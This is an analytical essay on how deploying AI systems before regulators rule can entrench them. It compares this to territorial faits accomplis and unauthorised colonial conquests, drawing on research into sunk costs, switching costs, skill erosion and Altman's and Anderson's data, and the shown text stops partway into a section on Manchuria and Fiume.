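# AI deployment as a fait accompli: how early release narrows what regulators can do later

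## What a fait accompli is and why a deployed technology is hard to withdraw

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one side takes without the other's consent, expecting the other to accept the loss rather than escalate. The term comes from diplomacy and war, where it usually describes a government that occupies land and waits to see whether anyone will fight to get it back. Technology regulators can face a similar situation when a company puts a product into use before they have decided whether to allow it. By the time they decide, people may have come to rely on the product, and banning it would mean taking it away from them.

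Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies how states seize territory, explains the fait accompli by comparing ways to steal a wallet. A thief can overpower the owner, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and leave him to decide whether a chase is worth the trouble. The grab is the fait accompli, and unlike a threat, which works only if the owner complies, it succeeds if he does nothing. The size of the prize also matters, because an owner who would let a few coins go would fight for his house. Governments have tried such grabs often enough since 1918 for researchers to count how many lasted.

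A company makes a similar move when it deploys an AI system (makes it available for real use by the public, customers or its own staff) before a regulator has ruled on it. The comparison is imperfect, because a state that tries to retake an island may lose the war, whereas a regulator can fine a company or shut it down and so has little to fear from it. If the regulator still gives way, the likely reason is that much of the disruption from withdrawing the system would fall on other people, such as the clinic or school that now works with it. The need for consent is also less clear than it is at a border, because often no rule requires a company to get permission, and in those cases it can launch without breaking any rule.

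### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard account of why late regulation is hard in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It applies even when nobody is deliberately trying to force regulators' hands. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see those harms, but other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing it means changing many of them too.

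*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites scholars who say generative AI fits this pattern, since companies released it faster than governments made policy and many of the risks became known only once the systems were widely used. The time regulators have to act varies widely. Coding assistants spread through the software profession within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. When a company deploys a system only internally, regulators may not know there is a decision to make. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee these systems but can compel companies to provide it only if oversight is already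 in place.

Collingridge proposed ways to handle the dilemma and did not intend it as a reason for despair, though readers often take it that way. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and that it does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling point to other remedies in the book that later writers neglect, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment as it develops, and choosing many small units over a few very large ones.

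The philosopher Marvin Croy objects to Collingridge's general rule in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Correctability costs money, and Croy argues that nobody can know early on how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee smog, they could not have priced a system for monitoring it. His own, more modest proposal is that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. Croy's objection is a good one against the general rule, but it has less force against particular precautions, such as keeping a manual procedure in working order, because an organisation can estimate their yearly cost without knowing which harm will occur.

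### Sunk costs and switching costs

Sunk costs and switching costs both make people reluctant to undo a deployment. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. A switching cost is the money or effort it would take to move to an alternative. A rational regulator would ignore sunk costs and count switching costs in full.

Sunk costs influence people's decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to fund the rest. When the company had spent nothing and the question was whether to spend $1 million on the same idea, 10 of 60 said yes. The remaining cost was the same in both versions,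 so the difference came from the money already spent.

Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who had turned the bias into a strategy. He said the trick was to start building plants without the anti-nuclear movement noticing. By the time opponents challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the project. The strategy is to create a fait accompli. Arkes and Blumer call the reasoning irrational, which is a little too quick. The material already in the ground is not in itself a reason to continue, but finishing a half-built plant is cheaper than building a new one, and that saving lies in the future.

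Elected politicians seem more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy than ordinary citizens. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to sitting lawmakers in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one problem, which two of the researchers describe in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), a government loan programme had not earned back its original investment. The lawmakers voted to extend it far more often than citizens did, and a bigger shortfall did not deter them. They were also more likely than citizens to favour whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Reputation may be part of the explanation, since Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that people trust decision makers who escalate a commitment. A hypothetical loan programme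 is quite different from a ban on a popular product, but the sunk-cost fallacy and a preference for the status quo would both favour whoever deploys first.

Switching costs involve no such mistake. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that they arise whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another, as when someone learns a new software package or moves a bank account. Sellers therefore compete hard for new customers with low introductory prices, then earn the money back once leaving is costly for those customers.

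Economists call it lock-in when switching costs keep a technology in use even though a better choice was once available. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed in a model that small accidents can decide which of two competing technologies an economy adopts, that the winner need not be the more efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. Klemperer notes that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the details of the usual example, the QWERTY keyboard. But even if no rival keyboard is really much better, he argues, there was a chance in the 1800s that someone would later develop a superior one, and it is not clear what could have persuaded early typists to wait for it.

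### What makes a deployed AI system costly to give up

Lost skill is the least visible of these obstacles to withdrawal, because skill fades while everything appears to be going well. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people either work unaided and earn an amount equal to their skill (between 0 and 1), or work with AI and earn a fixed benefit b. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy peers who earn more. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, the population goes back only if b drops below a much lower threshold, 0.32 in Lambiotte's standard setting, because anyone who tries working unaided starts with almost no skill and earns little until it returns. Without skill loss, the two thresholds would be the same.

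A temporary price cut can therefore have permanent effects. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte raised the benefit of using AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it again. If the period lasted longer than about sixteen times the average interval between a person's decisions, the population kept using AI afterwards. For people who reconsider once a week, that is about four months. Nobody has fitted the model to a real workforce, but two of its qualitative results are useful. Whether people can return to working unaided at all depends on how fast they relearn the skill. And in the standard setting, skill held by someone still working unaided contributed about three times as much to a return as the same skill held by an AI user, which is an argument for keeping some people in practice.

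Rebuilt workflows are a more visible obstacle to withdrawal. Firms that use AI coding agents have configured them, given them permissions and connected them to their testing pipelines. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that moving work to cheaper open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide, which users currently forgo. Some of that money pays for reliability, so the figure overstates the cost of switching, and according to the paper a large enough price gap would overcome that cost. Forced moves can also fail without anyone noticing. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications whose provider had withdrawn the underlying AI model, found that in a fair share of failures the software caught the error and displayed it as though it were the model's answer.

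*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep full legal authority over a system and physical access to the off switch, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Switching then also means building an alternative or going without one in the meantime. Independent fallback systems and tested transition procedures make this easier if they have been set up beforehand.

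Users also grow attached to a particular model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines users' campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, argues that habits and expectations formed around one model may not carry over to another that does the same job. A regulator who checks only whether a substitute performs as well will miss this loss.

Invested capital and organised beneficiaries make a deployed technology hard to withdraw mainly through politics. The money in a finished data centre is sunk, but its owners still expect income from it and will fight to protect that income. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer, and expects the public to resist it too if AI has become part of work and private life. Even Barnett's preferred plan, which would halt the development of more powerful systems, would let people keep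 using existing ones, partly to make the plan more politically acceptable.

The disruption a regulator must consider depends on whether it withdraws one product or a whole class of systems. If it withdraws one chatbot, users have to switch to a rival. If it withdraws the whole class, they have to go back to doing the work unaided, and they feel the full effect of the skills they have lost.

### What a regulator can still do

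A regulator has five options for overseeing a system: refuse it entry to the market, attach conditions to it, suspend it, recall it, or make its maker pay for harm. All five are easy to use before release. In the EU's regulatory sandboxes, for instance, developers test systems under supervision before selling them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes how authorities can suspend or end a sandbox test that reveals serious risks. At that stage, the system has few customers who might object.

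Once a system is deployed, regulators can no longer refuse its release, at least for the version in use, whether or not anyone depends on it. Of their remaining powers, dependence weakens recall the most, because a recall forces users to give up the system completely and permanently. Suspension is the next most affected, since a hospital can probably work on paper for a week, but whether it can do so for six months depends on whether anyone remembers how. Conditions and liability are weakened less, because users keep the system while the maker changes it or pays damages. Even so, a company that is sure its product will never be recalled has less reason to accept an expensive condition, and damages large enough to bankrupt the maker would take the product away from its users just as a recall would.

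The decision to withdraw comes down to a comparison. A regulator withdraws a system when

H > B + S + P

where H is the harm that withdrawal avoids, B the benefits that users lose, S the switching cost and P the political cost to whoever decides. All four look forward. Sunk costs have no place in B or S and enter only through P, because voters and politicians care about them. The condition describes how regulators behave, and someone asking what they ought to do would leave out much of P.

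Suppose a system does 100 units of harm (H) and brings 80 units of benefit (B). Before release, users have nothing to retrain or rebuild (S is zero) and the government would lose little support by refusing the system (P is small), so the harm outweighs the other terms and a regulator refuses it. Two years later, H and B are the same, but withdrawal would burden users with 15 units of retraining and rebuilding and lose the government 10 units of support. B + S + P is now 105, which is more than H, so the regulator lets the system stay. Early release therefore lets a company keep a system in use when H lies between B and B + S + P, even though a regulator would have refused it at the start. Real estimates of H are much rougher than this, and use in the field may improve them, so waiting for better information also has value.

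### Deliberate moves and unplanned dependence

The nuclear executive acted deliberately, but in Lambiotte's model the population ends up unable to go back even though nobody plans it. Many real cases fall in between. A company that cuts its prices to win customers wants to lock them in, but may never think about the regulator. Barnett adds that there is no clear sign of when dependence, or any of the other developments that could make restraint impossible, has become irreversible, so a government can pass that point without anyone intending it.

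Whether a company meant to make its product hard to withdraw does not change the cost of withdrawing it, since retraining a workforce costs the same either way. Intent matters afterwards, because a regulator who accepts a deliberate fait accompli teaches other companies that the tactic works. That is a reason to penalise the company even while leaving the product in place. If the dependence was unplanned, a penalty does little to address it, and fallback systems and retained skills do more. The best evidence of intent is usually whether the company launched while a ruling was pending or after an official had told it not to, and what its managers said at the time.

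Of the ten cases that follow, two are sets of data on seized territory, two are episodes from technology regulation and six are from AI. Each account describes who acted first, what came to depend on the change, who tried to reverse it, what harm or expense the attempt caused and how it ended. Acceptance includes formal approval, exemptions and cases where officials stop enforcing a rule. Reversal can be partial. Attempts at reversal are the most informative evidence, because a company facing withdrawal has a strong incentive to exaggerate what its users would lose.

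## Land seized since 1918: how often the seizure held

Scholars of war have written much more about threats than about faits accomplis. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) compares how often states have taken territory from one another by each method since the end of the First World War. An early version of the article lists 105 land grabs between 1918 and 2015, and 12 cases in which a government gave up territory in response to a threat. From 1945 onwards, the totals are 75 and 1. The published version runs to 2016 and lists 112 and 13, but the figures on how long the gains lasted are based on the earlier count of 105.

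### What counts as a land grab

Altman defines a land grab as the military seizure of part of another state's territory by a government that means to keep it and hopes to avoid a war. He classes attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force, because the attacker has to defeat the other army and cannot expect the defender to accept the loss. In slides on the same research, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) cites Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 as an example of brute force, Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938 as coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a fait accompli.

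For coercion, Altman counts only threats that governments made publicly. This leaves out rulers who gave way after a private warning, or who saw an army gathering at the border and offered a province before anyone asked. The count of 12 is therefore probably too low, though secret ultimatums would have to be very common to close a gap of 93 cases.

The comparison also counts only gains, so it doesn't show how often threats and grabs fail, which a government choosing between them would want to know. Altman's data provide part of the answer for grabs, because he followed what happened to the land afterwards.

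### How long the seizures lasted

When the original dispute ended, the state that had seized the land still held it in 52 of the 105 cases. Ten years after the seizure, it held the land in 50 cases, 42 of them without interruption. The ten-year figures come from a total somewhat smaller than 105 because Altman excluded seizures after 2005, for which ten years had not yet passed.

Most of the losses came before the dispute ended, when governments lost 53 of their 105 gains. The number they still held fell by only two over the following years, and some of that drop may come from leaving out recent cases. A government that held the land when the dispute ended usually still held it a decade later.

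Time may make a seizure harder to undo, as the new owner strengthens its hold and other governments get used to the new border. Or the victims who were willing and able to fight may have done so at once, leaving only those who were never going to fight. Altman's totals fit both explanations. The difference matters for lessons about delay, because under the second explanation a victim loses little by waiting, since it had already decided not to act.

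An overall failure rate of one half can understate how often the state that moved first lost the land it seized. Of the 105 seizures, 28 were retaliatory, meaning that a state which had just lost territory seized land in return, and most of these retook what the state had lost. If Argentina takes an island and Britain takes it back, a dataset may record one seizure that failed and one that held. The failure rate would be 50%, even though Argentina, which moved first, ended up with nothing.

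If all 28 retaliatory grabs held, they made up 28 of the 52 successes, so only 24 of the 77 initial grabs held, or 31%. If only 15 of the 28 held, a bare majority, then 37 of the 77 initial grabs held, or 48%. The success rate for initial grabs was therefore probably between roughly 30% and 50%, which would mean that a government that made one was more likely to lose the land than to keep it. This is an inference from Altman's totals, and it assumes that states that retook their land generally still had it when the dispute ended.

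### How victims got their land back

Victims recovered territory mainly by sending troops back quickly, before the seizer had settled in, or by going to war. War followed 28 of the 77 initial grabs (a separate count from the 28 retaliatory ones), or more than a third, even though the tactic is meant to avoid war.

Demanding the land back under threat of force almost never worked. Altman found one exception, in 1937, when Japan demanded that Soviet troops leave islands they had occupied in the Amur River, on the border with Japanese-controlled Manchuria, and the troops withdrew.

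A Japanese study reached much the same result with different cases. Onishi (2023), in *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* ("Compellence and coercive diplomacy as a response to faits accomplis"), reviewed 104 military threats that governments made between 1946 and 2001 and identified ten that aimed to undo a fait accompli. Onishi used the term more broadly than Altman does, so the ten cases include the invasion of Kuwait and several disputes that were not about land. Only one threat succeeded. In 1962 the United States got the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba, but had to make concessions in return, including removing its own missiles from Turkey.

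Ten cases is a small sample. Threats of all kinds succeeded about a third of the time after 1945, and at that rate ten threats would produce one success or none about 10% of the time by chance. But Altman's evidence supports the same conclusion, and Onishi has a plausible explanation. A government that carries out a fait accompli has usually convinced itself beforehand that its opponent won't fight or won't win, and it interprets any later threat in that light. Once it has taken the land, it may also be unable to give it back without humiliation.

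These governments were often badly wrong. In all nine failures, the side that made the threat then used force, and in six of them force restored the earlier situation. Saudi Arabia occupied the Buraimi oasis in Arabia in 1952, and Britain retook it in 1955 after a blockade and an attempt at arbitration had failed. Ethiopia recovered the border town of Badme from Eritrea in 1999. In the other three cases the change survived. Egypt kept the Suez Canal, Israel kept the Sinai through the fighting of 1969 and 1970 (it later returned the land under a peace treaty), and an arbitration tribunal awarded Pakistan the disputed post it had occupied in the Rann of Kutch. Governments don't make threats over land they hardly care about, so the share of all seizures that are reversed is surely lower than six in nine.

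### The Falklands and Abu Musa

Two island seizures about ten years apart show how much the outcome depends on whether the victim or its protector decides to fight. Britain was the power that might have intervened in both.

Argentina invaded the Falklands in April 1982. Its military government thought Britain had more pressing concerns than distant islands, and had noticed that Margaret Thatcher's government was cutting the navy to save money. It also expected the United States to stay neutral. According to Onishi, it had not prepared to defend the islands against a British return, and it held to its view even after American officials repeatedly warned that the United States would side with Britain and that a British attack was coming. British troops landed in May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered in June. The war killed about 900 people.

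Iranian troops landed on Abu Musa, an island in the Persian Gulf, at the end of November 1971. The emirate of Sharjah claimed the island but could not defend it alone. Britain was responsible for defending Sharjah, but it was about to end its protection of the Gulf emirates and did not resist. Sharjah had just agreed, under pressure, to let Iran station troops on part of the island, so the landing was not entirely without consent, but Iran seized the nearby Tunb islands without any agreement. The United Arab Emirates, which Sharjah joined days later, has claimed the islands ever since, and Iran has kept them.

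Abu Musa is closer to the usual pattern for islands. Altman counts 36 island grabs since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and only the Falklands led to a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. The risk of war was far lower for islands than the one in three for initial grabs as a whole, presumably because many islands are remote and have few or no people.

### Why seize land instead of bargaining for it

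Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so in principle there should be some division of the land, or payment for it, that both would prefer to the risk of fighting. Why, then, do states seize land and risk war when they could negotiate?

Ahmer Tarar, a political scientist, addressed this with a game-theory model in 2016. An article in War on the Rocks describes his explanation as a commitment problem, in which two sides could agree on a deal but one cannot rely on the other to keep it. The standard example is a state whose military advantage is temporary. Its neighbour may promise it a share of the disputed land next year, but will have no reason to keep that promise once the advantage is gone. The state can avoid relying on the promise by taking the land now.

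Uncertainty is the other main explanation for war in theories of bargaining. A government knows better than its rivals how hard it would fight, and it has a reason to exaggerate, so its rivals discount what it says, sometimes too much. On this account, a state that seizes land is betting that the owner is bluffing, and wars such as the Falklands War start when that bet is wrong.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a grab can succeed where a threat would fail. A state gains by fighting for a piece of land only if

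pV > c

where p is its chance of winning, V the value of the land and c the cost of the war. Suppose an island is worth 50 to each of two states, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would cost each of them 30. Fighting then brings an expected 25 and costs 30, so neither side wants to start. If the challenger demands the island and threatens war, the owner can work out that the threat is empty and refuse. If the challenger puts troops ashore overnight, it is the owner who must decide whether to spend 30 for an expected 25, and the owner does better to leave them there.

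The tactic suits small prizes because an owner will fight for a large enough one. If the island were worth 100, the owner would expect to win back 50 and lose 30 in a war, so it would fight. A seizer that underestimates V, or forgets that the owner may also value its reputation, gets a war it did not want.

Surprise helps too, because a land grab comes without the warning a demand would give. The National Interest's *South China Sea* points out that a state that makes a demand reveals what it wants, and its target can use the time to prepare.

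### Refusing to recognise a seizure

A government that cannot or will not retake land can still refuse to accept that the new owner has any right to it, which diplomats call non-recognition. Before the First World War, most governments regarded conquest as an ordinary way to acquire land. O'Mahoney (2018), in *Denying the Spoils of War*, traces the modern form of non-recognition to January 1932, when Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would not recognise any treaty that Japan imposed on China after attacking Manchuria. The League of Nations adopted the principle two months later.

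Refusing to recognise a conquest rarely gets the land back. O'Mahoney examined 21 cases, including Manchuria, Cyprus and Crimea, and concluded that the policy is ineffective at forcing conquerors out and at deterring later ones. The Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus has governed its part of the island for decades, though only Turkey recognises it. O'Mahoney argues that governments persist with non-recognition because it is a symbolic sanction. By refusing to approve a conquest, they remind one another that the rule against conquest still stands, and each can see that the others know it.

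Withholding recognition may also have a practical use, because it keeps the question of legal title open. During the Second World War the Allies withdrew the recognition that some of them had given to Italy's conquest of Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria, and after the war both countries were independent again. South Africa held Namibia, and Indonesia held East Timor, for more than twenty years without general recognition, and both territories later became independent. Defeat, rebellion and political change at home did far more than any declaration to end these occupations, but when the occupier weakened, there was no settled legal title to overturn.

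Non-recognition is therefore an in-between outcome, in which governments leave a change in place without approving it. Similarly, a regulator that declines to act against a product accepts it in practice, but may find it easier to act later if it has never approved the product.

### When seizures succeed

Altman's later paper, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), finds that attempts to take over entire states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than earlier researchers had realised. Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large territory, whereas more recent ones have tended to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They have also increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no defending troops. Altman disputes the common view that conquest all but died out because governments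 had come to accept that borders should not change by force, and concludes that the danger of war restrains governments today more than any objection to changing a border.

Garrisons seem to matter a good deal. Colas (2022), an American army officer drawing on Altman's research, notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that most faits accomplis since 1990 have taken place on land with no garrison. Even a small force can act as a tripwire, because an invader has to fight it, which makes it much harder for its government to do nothing. But owners may also leave land ungarrisoned because they don't value it much, so some of the apparent effect of garrisons is probably due to the value of the land. Colas adds that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail, which fits the pattern of early losses in the 2017 data.

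The seizure of Crimea was large but met little resistance. According to Colas, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. Ukraine had troops there, so a garrison does not always prevent a seizure.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the research to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. Conquest attempts are a wider category than land grabs, so this total is not simply an update of the 105. According to the summary in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest, and miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since 1945. Success therefore depends partly on how well the seizer has judged the victim.

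One reason may be that those who seize land do not always want the land itself. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that since 1945 the material or ethnic value of a territory has seldom explained why a state tried to take it. Often those responsible wanted to be seen taking it, and many were military officers hoping for promotion or political office. Such an officer gains from the seizure itself, and may not consider carefully whether his country can keep the land or how damaging a war would be.

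### How far the comparison with regulation goes

A regulator with the right powers can order a company to stop, and courts will enforce the order. In the inequality above, the regulator therefore has a high chance of winning and loses little by acting. So the poor record of threats against states is weak evidence about threats against companies. It would be more relevant where a regulator's powers are in doubt or the company operates from another country.

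Land seizures and technology deployments are also hard to reverse for different reasons. A state holds seized land mainly with its army, and it tends to pick places where few people live. A deployed technology is harder to withdraw when more people use it, so a company seeks large numbers of users. The people affected may also differ on whether they want a reversal. Most Falkland Islanders wanted the British back, but the users of a popular product usually want to keep it.

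Seizures in Altman's data that outlasted the dispute usually went on to last ten years, but the totals don't show whether time was the cause, so their timing is limited evidence about technology. There is a more direct reason to think delay matters with a product, because switching costs tend to grow with use. Waiting may therefore weaken a regulator's position, even if it didn't weaken the position of states whose land was seized.

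Altman chose territory as the best single issue on which to compare threats with faits accomplis, and he leaves open whether the result holds for other issues. Four of Onishi's ten cases are a little evidence on that question, because they concern something other than seizing land: Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping in 1967, and the anti-aircraft missiles that Syria moved into Lebanon in 1981. Opponents eventually undid three of the four, two by force and one through a threat combined with a deal.

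The Suez Canal is the one seizure that lasted, and also the closest to a deployed technology, because it was a working service that many countries relied on. Before nationalising it, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, judged that Britain was most likely to attack immediately afterwards, when it did not have enough forces nearby. He expected world opinion to move towards Egypt over the following weeks, making an attack harder to justify. Britain and France attacked three months later, which surprised him, but the United States and the Soviet Union pressed them to stop, and Egypt kept the canal.

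## Conquests made without orders and accepted afterwards

Governments have sometimes acquired land they had never decided to take. A soldier, colonial official or trader seized it without orders, and ministers at home then had to decide whether to keep it or give it back. Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024) studies these cases. The expansion was inadvertent only for the ministers, since the person who seized the land usually acted deliberately.

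In 1843 Charles Napier, a general in the East India Company's army, conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan. The company's directors condemned him and called for the land's return, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the conquest "unconscionable folly". Britain kept Sind anyway. According to Anderson, ministers would never have approved the conquest beforehand, but William Gladstone, a cabinet member, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it".

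Conquests made without orders resemble a company's dealings with its regulator more closely than a quarrel between two states does. Britain had authority over Napier and could have ordered him out of Sind, but it hesitated, as a regulator may with a popular product. It had no authority over Argentina's government in 1982 and had to fight to get the Falklands back. A commander or company that acts first also tends to know more about what is happening than the government or regulator that is supposed to control it.

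A government that kept a conquest gained land, but a regulator gains nothing so direct by leaving a product on the market. Another difference is that most of the people who seized land worked for the state or had its backing. Anderson regards the few entirely private seizures as citizens usurping the state's authority, which is a little different from employees exceeding their instructions.

Carl Peters, who founded a private German colonisation society, acted most like a company launching a product without approval. He signed treaties with East African chiefs in late 1884. In February 1885, according to *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* (2009), the Kaiser used those treaties to place about 60,000 square miles under German protection. *Inadvertent Annexation in East Africa*, Anderson's chapter on the case, opens with Peters's later claim that the government had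 done everything it could to stop him, though Peters had an obvious interest in taking the credit. When he claimed more land in Kenya and Uganda a few years later, the government rejected the claims because it feared a conflict with Britain.

### Why governments could not stop their own officers

Anderson explains the unauthorised seizures as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who has different aims and better information. An officer on a frontier saw local threats and opportunities every day and wanted to act on them. Ministers had to consider the rest of the empire and the other great powers, and usually preferred to wait. The officer could also expect his government to support him if he got into trouble, which made it easier to take risks.

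A principal can try to choose obedient agents, punish disobedient ones or monitor them closely. Empires had too many remote posts to be selective about who filled them, and it was hard to punish an officer whom the public admired. Monitoring was slow. When an explorer annexed the Amur basin for Russia in 1850, St Petersburg had to wait at least five months for a reply to a message. Shortly before a British official started the conquest of Zululand in 1879, the colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph."

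### What the data show

Anderson collected 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power used coercion to gain territory that someone else lived on or claimed, and meant to keep it. Of the 251 he could classify, 55 (22%) had no prior authorisation. Britain and France account for 39 of the 55. *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, an earlier article by Anderson, put the share at nearly 25%. The true figure may be higher, because embarrassed governments had reason to hide what had happened.

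Anderson measured monitoring by whether the territory had a telegraph station connected to the global network at the time. Unauthorised gains made up 8% of the total in territories with a station and 38% in those without one. Telegraph lines spread gradually and tended to reach nearby places first, so he controlled for the year, the distance from the capital and several other factors, which reduced the difference from 30 percentage points to 23.

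He also compared risky gains with safer ones. A gain counted as risky if, for example, the land bordered another great power or belonged to one of its allies. Of the risky gains, 9% were unauthorised, compared with 32% of the others. With the same controls, the difference was 14 percentage points. This result is less secure than the one for the telegraph, because it loses statistical significance when Anderson controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised gains took place.

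The main limit of the data is that they include only land that governments kept. They therefore show how many successful conquests began without orders, but not how often governments accepted an unauthorised one. If governments rejected 20 other unauthorised conquests, they accepted 73% of them overall, but if they rejected 200, they accepted only 22%. Nobody knows how many they rejected, because an officer who claimed an island and was told to give it up left little trace in the records.

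The two statistical findings are also harder to interpret because rejected conquests are missing from the data. Unauthorised gains may be rare in risky places because officers avoided those places, or because governments gave the land back. The telegraph may have deterred officers, or it may have let ministers cancel seizures early. A regulator would welcome either effect, but only deterrence prevents the unauthorised act.

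Ten of the 55 unauthorised gains took place despite a telegraph connection, so fast communication did not always prevent them. Great powers have made no such gain since Japan took Manchuria in 1931 and 1932, which Anderson attributes partly to better communications and firmer civilian control of armies. But he also cites data from Altman and Lee suggesting that about one in five attempted conquests since 1950 may have lacked civilian orders. His examples come from Nigeria, Thailand and Ecuador, where leaders had telephones but their generals did not always obey them.

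### Three pressures to keep the land

Once an officer had taken territory, ministers found giving it back harder than refusing him permission would have been. Anderson attributes this to sunk costs, political support for the officer at home, and national prestige.

By the time a government heard of a conquest, soldiers had usually done most of the fighting, and giving up the land seemed to waste the lives of those who had died. This was partly the sunk-cost fallacy, but, as with a half-built nuclear plant, the remaining cost really was lower than the full cost. The government mainly had to pay to govern and defend the land.

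The officer could draw political support from the public, other politicians or the army. People tended to side with their countrymen regardless of who had started the fight, and ministers who objected risked looking unpatriotic. Some who seized land sought this support in advance. Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his 1890 expedition into what became Rhodesia, so that the government in London would feel obliged to rescue them if anything went wrong.

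Ministers also worried that withdrawal would make their country look weak to its rivals and to the people it ruled. Tsar Nicholas I kept the Amur basin on the principle that the Russian flag, once raised, must never come down. Of these pressures, prestige probably applies least to regulation, because enforcing a ban tends to make a regulator look stronger than backing down does.

Governments did have one general reason to refuse a conquest, to restore discipline, but Anderson thinks it usually counted for less than the other pressures. Refusing also meant admitting in public that the government had lost control, which it could hide by accepting quickly.

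### Tonkin, given up in 1874 and kept in 1883

French naval officers seized Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam, twice in ten years. France already ruled the south, and in 1873 its governor there, Admiral Dupré, repeatedly asked to occupy Hanoi. The prime minister told him not to involve France in Tonkin for any reason. Dupré then sent an officer, François Garnier, to settle a dispute over a French arms dealer. Garnier's written orders were not to intervene, but according to Anderson, he told his brother he had been given a free hand. No one knows what Dupré told him privately.

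Garnier attacked the Hanoi citadel on 20 November and captured it in under two hours, then took the region's other main strongholds within a month. Ministers could do little to stop him, since a letter from Saigon took at least 11 days to reach Hanoi. On 21 December the Black Flags, a Chinese armed band, killed him in an ambush. The government ordered a withdrawal three days after Dupré cabled the news to Paris, and French troops had left by February 1874.

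Ministers were mainly worried about Europe. Prussia had defeated France less than three years earlier, and the minister for the navy and colonies wrote that the country had no allies. He feared that Britain and Germany would resent a conquest in Asia and retaliate against France in Europe. Few people in France cared about Tonkin, so the government lost little support by withdrawing.

In 1882 Henri Rivière went to Hanoi with orders to "avoid gunfire", and within a month he had taken the citadel. The government told him to go no further but left him in place for most of a year. In March 1883 a new cabinet under Jules Ferry decided to take control of Tonkin, by force if necessary. Later that month Rivière captured a second citadel and told a friend that the government would now have to act. The Black Flags killed him in May. Parliament had already approved money for the campaign by 351 votes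 to 48, and it approved the money again, unanimously, on the day the news of his death reached Paris.

This time ministers talked constantly about honour. One said it was too late to abandon a country where the French flag had flown for eight years. They also based their decision on an expected risk that was much lower than the real one. Most French officials assumed that China, which had long received tribute from Vietnam's rulers, would not fight for Tonkin, but it did, in a war that lasted from December 1883 to June 1885. Combat in the conquest and the war killed or wounded more than 4,200 men on the French side, and disease killed another 5,200.

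The two episodes are unusually alike, but they differed in more than expected risk. Some French leaders already wanted Tonkin before Rivière set out, and an earlier prime minister had planned to take it by force. Support for staying was also much stronger in 1883 than in 1874. We therefore can't tell from Tonkin whether fear of other powers would have outweighed strong pressure to keep the land.

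### Manchuria and Fiume

Japanese and Italian leaders risked provoking other powers if they kept the land, and losing their jobs or their lives if they gave it up. Both governments had modern communications but weak control over their armies.

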